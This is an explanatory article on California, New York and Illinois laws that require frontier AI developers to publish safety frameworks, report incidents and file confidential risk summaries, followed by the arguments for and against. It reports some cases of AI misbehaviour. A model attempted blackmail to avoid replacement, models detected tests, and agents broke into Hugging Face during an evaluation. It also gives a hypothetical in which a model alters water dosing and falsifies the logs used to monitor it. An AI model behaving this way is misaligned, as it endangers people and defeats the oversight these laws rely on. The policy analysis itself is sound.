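# Should AI developers have to report detailed model information to US state governments?

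## What developers must report, and to whom

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to disclose how they handle the risk of a catastrophe. Developers must publish some of this information on their websites and send the rest to state offices in confidence. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

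Supporters argue that a government cannot oversee a technology it knows little about. Opponents answer that the burden of reporting outweighs its benefits, that the reports put secrets at risk, and that they should go to the federal government if they are required at all. A third group thinks the reports ask for too little. Much of this argument depends on what the statutes require. They mostly call for written descriptions of a company's procedures and summaries of its tests, and the company does not have to hand over the model itself.

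### From one vetoed bill to three laws

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state attorney general. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor and file a statement of compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill defined an incident more broadly than any law now in force. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine what the model does, could count even if nobody was hurt, if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

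SB 1047 also went well beyond reporting, for instance by requiring a means of shutting a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. He turned to a working group of academic experts, whose 2025 report favored transparency. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on that advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. SB 53 dropped the audit and the 72-hour deadline. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

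Both provisions later became law in other states. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments she had negotiated with its sponsors, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). That version replaced the original text with California's wording and included a 72-hour deadline. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the Senate by 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026 and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill, which included the audit requirement, on July 6.

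Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because the three texts are so similar and developers offer their models nationwide. That standard may soon change. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026), and on November 18 his office announced next steps on mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Hochul has said that New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

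### Which developers the laws reach

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bases developers' duties on computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those the developer later uses for fine-tuning and other material changes. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

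The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the RAISE Act's final wording, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds. The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

A frontier developer below the revenue line must still produce a short transparency report, report incidents, and avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that conceals an incident would break the law but face no fine under any of the three statutes.

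Most of the reporting concerns catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
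- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These definitions exclude information that people could find in much the same form from ordinary sources, and lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The definitions also do not cover discrimination by a hiring model, or harm that spreads slowly across a million people without amounting to a single incident.

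### What the public sees

The longest document is the frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer has to write one, post it on its website and then comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics:

1. how the company takes account of national and international standards and of industry best practice;
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them;
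3. the mitigations it applies in light of those assessments;
4. how it reviews the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. how it updates the framework, and when a modified model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
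8. how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. the internal governance that ensures the company carries out these processes;
10. how it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get around oversight.

The legislatures specified which topics a framework must cover but let each company decide what to say about them. A developer can therefore satisfy the second item even if its threshold for danger is very lax. Each company must then follow its own framework, because breaching it violates the law. New York's wording is slightly stricter. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. Illinois's framework requirement begins on January 1, 2028.

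The developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework is meant to be read online by the public. None of the three statutes requires the developer to send it to the state, although New York's office can require this by rule.

The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only give its website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. A system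 card, the long technical document that many AI companies already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, and it delays the start of its framework requirement but not its transparency report requirement.

Developers may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

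If a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, or misleads readers about whether it follows its framework, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty based on the severity of the violation. No one else can sue to collect it. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same caps apply to violations involving the confidential reports. SB 53 separately lets employees responsible for safety sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

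### What only the state sees

Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the statutes define as making it available to a third party. A developer could therefore use a powerful model internally for months without publishing a report. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, by default every three months, which partly fills this gap.

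Developers largely decide how much information such a summary contains. The laws don't prescribe a minimum length, a set of tests or a template, and the word "any" seems to limit the duty to assessments the company has chosen to make. California also lets a developer choose a different reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing, while in New York and Illinois the state office has to agree to the change.

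In California, developers send the summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which handles disasters and cybersecurity. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal for both the summaries and incident reports. New York assigned this work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Illinois uses its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. All three states exempt the summaries from public records requests and restrict which officials may read them.

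Incident reports go through the same offices, and here smaller frontier developers have the duty too. A critical safety incident is any of the following, in all three states:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or exfiltration (removal from the developer's systems), if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
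3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it leads to death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the way it does so shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone has suffered harm. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and hurts nobody with them, the theft is not a reportable incident, which makes the requirement clearly narrower than SB 1047's. Oddly, SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which counts stolen weights if they lead to property loss. An employee responsible for safety might therefore deal with an event that is a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting chapter.

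The report is brief. The state's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports. California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York gives it 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that spends a week confirming an incident it already had good reason to believe had occurred would miss New York's deadline but still have eight days left in California. Illinois also uses the reasonable-belief test, and it requires developers to send the report to the attorney general as well as the agency.

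If a critical safety incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. The ordinary incident report, which has a much longer deadline, is still due afterwards.

Each state office must produce a yearly report for the governor and the legislature with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. This duty begins on January 1 of 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

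All three laws allow a federal rule to substitute for state requirements. Cal OES and DIGIT may each designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers can then comply by following the federal rule, though in New York they must still send DIGIT a copy of each report. In Illinois, a federal rule could substitute for the whole act, but the standard is harder to meet because the rule would have to require independent audits.

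### Registration and audits

New York and Illinois, unlike California, bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state code, requires the statement to list the company's legal and trading names, its main address and its offices in the state, three contact people, and its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50% or more, so in many cases it will have no owners to list.

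A statement lasts two years in New York and one year in Illinois, but the developer must file again sooner if the model is sold or the information materially changes. The developer also pays a share of the office's running costs. A developer that fails to file a statement or correct a false one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the state office can impose this penalty itself after a hearing. Both offices must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statutes don't specify whether the list will include ownership data.

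DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, with a January 1 deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James, whose office enforces the act in court, announced a unit to pursue violations a week after the portal opened.

Only Illinois requires a yearly audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies as the main difference from the other two laws. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls.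 Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the agency and the attorney general.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor has no express duty to look for incidents that the company failed to report. California's SB 53 does not require audits, but the state has since enacted SB 813, a separate law that creates a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

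| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Receiving office | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the attorney general |
| Framework (large developers) | Public; yearly review | Public, "in detail"; yearly review | Public; yearly review |
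| Transparency report | By release day | By release day | By release day; risk summaries machine-readable |
| Internal-use risk summary (large developers) | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Incident with imminent risk to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
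| Registration and owners (large developers) | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit (large developers) | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### How detailed the information is

The information developers report ranges from the company's name, address and owners, to basic facts about a model, such as its release date and languages, to the company's account of its own procedures. The results of risk assessments and the description of an incident are the most revealing, though readers receive only summaries of the assessment results.

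None of the three statutes requires a developer to give the state its model weights, training code or full test logs. The statutes mention weights as something to protect. They also don't require a developer to describe a model's architecture or report exactly how much computing power it used. A separate California law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites.

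The Illinois auditor has the widest access and may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the public documents. The company can still require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

New York's requirements could grow because DIGIT decides what else belongs in the disclosure statement. The New York State Senate also gave DIGIT power to consider additional reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. It is hard to tell from the text how far DIGIT could go before a court objected.

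Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI but does not require frontier developers to file routine safety reports. When the attorney general receives a complaint about a system, he can demand information about its purpose, the kind of data behind it, its inputs and outputs, its known limitations, and how the company measures its performance and monitors it. Texas can therefore obtain details that the standing reports in the other three states do not contain, but only after someone has complained.

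### One developer's filings in 2027

Suppose a company had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and its next frontier model will be available in California, New York and Illinois. By January 1, 2027, it files disclosure statements with DIGIT and the Illinois agency. Its framework is already on its website because of California's law, and from that day the framework must also be detailed enough to meet New York's requirements. Every three months, the company sends each state's office a summary of the risks from internal use of its models. In March it releases the model and publishes a transparency report the same day. One document can serve all three states if the summaries are machine-readable.

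At 9 a.m. on Monday, May 3, the developer's engineers discover that the model changed the chemical dosing of a city's water while working as an agent for a water utility, and falsified the logs used to monitor it. Thousands of people could drink the water. This is an incident of the fourth kind because the model deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, and the catastrophic risk has clearly risen.

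- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, May 4, the company must alert an authority that can act, such as the police or the public health agency in that city.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, May 6, it must report to DIGIT in New York and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- By May 18 it must report to Cal OES.

The developer can amend these reports as it learns more. If it filed no reports, and each state's attorney general treated that as a single first violation, the penalties could total up to $3 million, or 0.15% of its 2026 revenue.

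These laws would not require the company to report the event to anyone if the model had altered the dosing through an ordinary error, the logs had been accurate, and the engineers had caught the change before anyone drank the water. The danger to the city would have been the same, but without injury or deception, the event would fit none of the four categories.

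## The case for mandatory reports

Supporters of the three laws argue in four steps:

1. The companies that build frontier models know far more about them than any government does.
2. A government without that knowledge will regulate too early and badly, or too late.
3. Voluntary disclosure won't fill the gap, because a company can stop disclosing whenever it likes, and candor can cost it.
4. A legal duty to report, with a ban on false statements, therefore gives governments evidence that they can't get any other way.

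*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. The report, written for Governor Newsom's working group, endorses no particular bill.

### What the companies know

The people who train a model see how it behaved in testing, which safeguards failed and what unreleased versions can do, while outsiders mostly see what the company shows them. As evidence, Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed to the public. The average score was 47% for disclosure about risks, 31% for how developers reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of models after release.

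The working group's evidence came largely from the companies. To show that the danger had grown since the veto, the group cited OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It also cited Anthropic's decision the next month to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. All of this came from documents that the companies wrote and chose to publish. Without them, California's experts would have had a much weaker basis for their advice.

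Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this research. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the company allows it.

### Too early or too late

The second step rests on the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in AI capabilities may leave it unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that governments need a long time to build offices that can regulate well, so a government that waits until it is certain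 may have nobody ready to regulate.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which is skeptical of regulation, argues that when regulators know little about a new technology, their prescriptive rules often do more harm than good. It recommends holding off on regulation. Supporters of reporting agree that regulators know little, but conclude that the state should first collect information. Legislators can then leave the industry alone if the reports reveal little danger, or write rules for the specific dangers they find.

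*SB 53* (2025), a July 2025 report by the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, traced the bill SB 53 back to an earlier veto message in which Governor Newsom asked for rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Governments sometimes act without a body of public evidence. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases of frontier models by August 2026 on criteria it had not specified (ARI 2026). Developers and the public cannot easily judge whether such decisions are right.

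### "Trust but verify"

The working group called its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do. Others then check the companies' claims, including outside evaluators, legally protected whistleblowers, and users who report incidents.

Bommasani and colleagues argue for this mainly from three histories.

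Engineers designed the early internet's protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. Researchers warned about security, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 alone, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had compromised 5–10% of them. Officials prosecuted Morris but didn't change the design, which became too entrenched to replace. The authors conclude that the chance to build in safety doesn't last.

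In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the health risks of smoking, while privately funding research that confirmed those risks. They later lobbied to limit the first warning label to one mild line. Lawsuits eventually exposed what they had known, and under a 1998 settlement they owed the states an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. The paper concludes that a company with private knowledge of a risk can distort public debate for decades, and that lawmakers need both disclosure and independent checks.

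In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute warned the American Petroleum Institute that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The paper draws from this fossil fuel case the lesson that gives its approach its name: to use the industry's expertise but have third parties assess its claims.

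The paper says it is not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and it points out that many of them have called for transparency.

These histories support the "verify" half better than they support disclosure. Outside scientists had published strong evidence against smoking by the 1950s, and computer scientists had described the internet's weaknesses years before Morris exploited them, but legislators did little with this information. The working group's more positive examples (pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts) show that an industry can do well under regulation. But seat belt laws require a specific safety measure, so a state that followed that example would be asking developers for much more than a report.

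In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a sequel, again with Scott Singer as a lead writer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) restates the evidence dilemma and describes SB 53 as a way to ease it by generating evidence for later policy. The sequel had more evidence to cite than its predecessor because dangers that were hypothetical in 2025 had since been documented. Models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. The paper also acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its system for checking what companies tell it and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

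### The record of voluntary disclosure

Companies published a good deal before any state required them to. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for handling severe risks, and four more joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy. At least eight of the twenty had therefore not kept their promise at the time of the count.

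Several large developers also published late or not at all in 2025:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25 and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the release had been experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI missed its own deadline of May 10 for a finished safety policy by more than three months. It launched Grok 4 on July 9 and published the model card in August.

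SB 53 would have left companies less room for these choices. A company probably couldn't have postponed the transparency report by calling a public release experimental, and it can no longer decide for itself what qualifies as a frontier model, although it still counts the computing operations itself.

Companies have retreated from promises about conduct as well. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* alleges more broadly that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own safety commitments within two years. SB 53 allows such retreats if the company publishes and justifies the change to its framework.

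The three 2025 cases show that a company decides for itself when a report is due, and that it can decide differently when it is in a hurry to launch. None of them shows a company hiding a danger it had found, so this record is milder than the tobacco comparison might suggest.

Developers that disclose more about their models can also look worse for it. In September 2025, staff of the same Assembly committee observed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) that model cards vary widely in depth, which can make some models look safer only because their developers have written less about them. In a list of alarming behavior by AI models, the staff singled out as especially troubling an experiment in which Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The public knew about this because Anthropic had run the experiment and published the result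 in its system card. A competitor that never ran such a test, or ran it and didn't disclose the result, would not have been on the list.

### Why a duty, and why this kind

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed SB 53. The company warned in its letter to the committee that, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Requiring every large developer to publish prevents any of them from gaining an advantage by publishing less.

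Anthropic gave other reasons in the letter. It would have preferred a federal law, but it wrote that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill's lighter treatment of small companies and its reliance on disclosure, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also said that the bill would formalize what Anthropic and several competitors already did.

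Anthropic had a commercial interest in the bill, because a company that already publishes a safety policy and long system cards needs little extra work to comply, while its less forthcoming competitors need more. Anthropic's support is still decent evidence that at least one frontier developer thought the requirements were manageable.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which argues that legislators should start with mandated transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. For example, by mid-2025 there was evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, which could lead a test to understate the danger. If a 2024 statute had required a specific test, companies might have kept running it to comply long after it stopped measuring anything useful.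 Under SB 53, a company can replace a poor test at once, as long as its framework and reports describe what it now does.

The three laws still have part of this problem, because their threshold of 10^26 operations is itself fixed in statute. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was already falling, so a dangerous model may eventually be trained with less than the threshold amount. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

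*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

### Why some reports go only to the state

The California working group preferred publication in most cases, because citizens, journalists and academics often notice a technology's harms before the government does. It made an exception for sensitive commercial information, which it argued a company can give to an agency at little risk if the agency keeps it secure. It also advised giving developers a chance to fix specific vulnerabilities before the public hears of them.

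Supporters care most about models that a company uses only internally, since transparency reports don't cover them. The committee's staff argued in September 2025 that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Biosecurity rules are a precedent, since they cover research inside a laboratory whether or not anything is released.

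Keeping the reports confidential was partly a concession. In July 2025, SB 53 would still have required large developers to publish their assessments of internal use. The September amendments, which the committee's staff described as a response to opponents, instead require developers to send Cal OES a confidential summary.

An agency can use these summaries to compare what several companies say in private, which a newspaper reader can't do. This matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, so an official who reads about it in one company's filing might have reason to ask the other companies about it. The drawback is that journalists and academics, whom the working group relied on to catch bad claims, never see the summaries.

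### The weakest step

Companies clearly know more about their models than governments do, and the 2025 cases are enough to show that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. The last step in the argument is the weakest. A legal duty makes companies produce reports, but the supporters' case depends on people being able to rely on them.

They rely heavily on SB 53's ban on false statements, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption seems fair, but it lets a company honestly underrate its model without breaking the law. The ban also does nothing about ignorance, since a company that never tested for a particular danger has no result to misstate. Bommasani and colleagues themselves doubt that developers alone can fully understand the risks of what they build.

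The attorney general is most likely to learn that a company has lied from insiders or auditors, and California's legislature weakened both routes. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so SB 53 does not protect an outside specialist whom a company hires to attack its model. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes had narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The September amendments also deleted the annual audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030.

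California has since passed two laws on auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Even where audits happen, evaluators work on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Illinois's mandatory audits, which will cover many of the same companies, should narrow this gap from 2028.

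Accurate reports can still be hard to use. In a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that requirements such as comparable transparency reports depend on prerequisites that OpenAI had not stated. The state laws have a similar problem. If two developers choose different tests and thresholds for danger, an official who reads accurate reports from both still won't know which model is riskier.

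Another weakness of incident reports is that companies may not file them. The California working group cited evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as adverse reactions to vaccines. It concluded that such systems work best when the people who report share an interest in fixing the problem, or when the law gives them an incentive to report.

Supporters would have to show that the statutory reports contain facts that the same companies would otherwise have left out. Comparing each developer's system cards from before and after January 2026 would be a start, although the companies' practices might have changed anyway. Supporters would also need evidence that someone can catch a false report. A successful enforcement case that began with an employee's tip or an auditor's finding would be stronger evidence than any number of unchecked reports.

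### Does information make anyone safer?

Some critics would object that even accurate reports prevent nothing. Bommasani and colleagues address the charge of "transparency washing", in which governments pursue disclosure and never get to anything more substantive. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way wants the government to decide whether a frontier model is safe before it is released to the public. ARI would keep disclosure but add independent checks and standards for what counts as adequate.

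Supporters concede much of this. The working group called transparency a means to accountability and said that it is often insufficient by itself. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. Their answer is that stronger measures need the information first. An official who vets models has to know which dangers to test for, and a court that hears a claim for damages has to learn what the company knew and when. Disclosure may also have some effect of its own. A large developer that publishes a framework has to follow it or risk a penalty, and one that publishes weak practices may lose customers to a competitor with better ones. (Whether companies really do behave better when they have to disclose is an empirical matter, and researchers have studied it in other industries.)

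This is a good answer to people who want the states to do nothing. It is less convincing to Sexton or ARI, who can accept that information comes first and still ask what will follow it. A developer with a lax threshold for danger could follow its framework exactly and report everything accurately. The state would then know about the risk, but nothing in SB 53 would allow it to stop the release.

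## The case against mandatory reports

Few opponents of the state laws want governments to know nothing about frontier models. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Congress to override state regulation of these models but left room for "light-touch" federal rules that could include transparency requirements (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, 2025). AI companies have also asked for one federal transparency rule in place of several state ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

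Opponents make five arguments, about compliance costs, the number of states involved, secrecy, what the rules target, and the effects of paperwork. These arguments rest on different facts, and some don't depend on the reports being expensive.

### Staff, time and small firms

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, has made the cost argument most fully. In the firm's paper *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wrote that a small company has to take people and money away from its product to write safety protocols, run assessments and prepare disclosures. A large company may employ hundreds of lawyers, while a startup often has no general counsel. Much of the compliance work is the same whatever a company's size, so it takes a larger share of a small company's resources. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study which found that after Europe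 introduced its privacy law, small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%.

Opponents also think the burden of reporting can make AI less safe. A small team that has to assess catastrophic harms has less time to fix the routine faults that affect more people. And a law that makes companies assess risks but not benefits may discourage them from releasing something useful.

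When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). OpenAI (2025) had written to Newsom that August to warn against a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. It said the act had made housing dramatically harder to build because few people had understood its broader effects. OpenAI asked the state to exempt smaller developers from duplicative rules.

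These objections apply only if small firms must file the reports. Thomas Woodside, a cofounder of the Secure AI Project, which cosponsored SB 53, called the worry about startups "overblown". He told Nolan that the law covers only companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that most of its requirements start at $500 million in revenue. Senator Scott Wiener's office said that some startup founders welcomed the bill.

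Woodside's reply rebuts most of what McCune said about SB 53 itself, because the law requires so little of smaller frontier developers. Perault and Ramaswamy published their essay before SB 53 was final, and they mainly criticized other legislation, including AB 1018, a California bill on discriminatory effects, and the original RAISE Act. That version of the RAISE Act could have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They called this provision a bigger threat to startups than compliance costs, and New York has since dropped it. Europe's privacy law is also a poor comparison, because it applies to small companies as well as large ones.

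Opponents also object to the burden on large developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called quarterly summaries of the risks from using models internally unnecessary. They said a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and they objected to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty.

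Some of these complaints are overstated, since the $1 million is a maximum, which the legislature had just cut from $10 million, and a developer can amend an incident report later. Supporters add that most of the work is not new. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the bill as making a handful of companies publish safety policies and model cards that most already shared, though inconsistently. Most had also signed a European code of practice that requires them to write such documents.

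The trade associations also complained that SB 53 was too easy on small firms. They pointed to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built a highly capable model, and quoted the governor's own working group, which had called thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "generally undesirable". Andreessen Horowitz had the opposite concern, that the law would severely harm small developers. The Chamber of Commerce's complaint that they would get too little scrutiny was closer to the text of the law, which spares startups by requiring less information from them.

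### Many states, many rules

In its letter, OpenAI complained of "a patchwork of state rules". Some of these rules were among the about 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or had signed Europe's code of practice. OpenAI had signed the code and committed to working with CAISI, so it would probably have qualified at once.

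Thierer worried that if dozens of states each define "high risk" or even "artificial intelligence" differently, a company has to work out which of its products each law covers. He also argued that the usual defense of state lawmaking, that states can experiment and learn from each other, fails when one or two large states set a standard that every national company has to meet.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, took the argument furthest in *AI at a Crossroads* (Frazier 2025). He told the same House subcommittee that AI developers cannot afford 50 different training runs, each of which may last months. When the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, farmers could comply by changing the pens for some of their animals. But a model trained to satisfy one state would differ from one trained for another, he argued, so in practice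 the strictest state would decide what everyone in the country could use.

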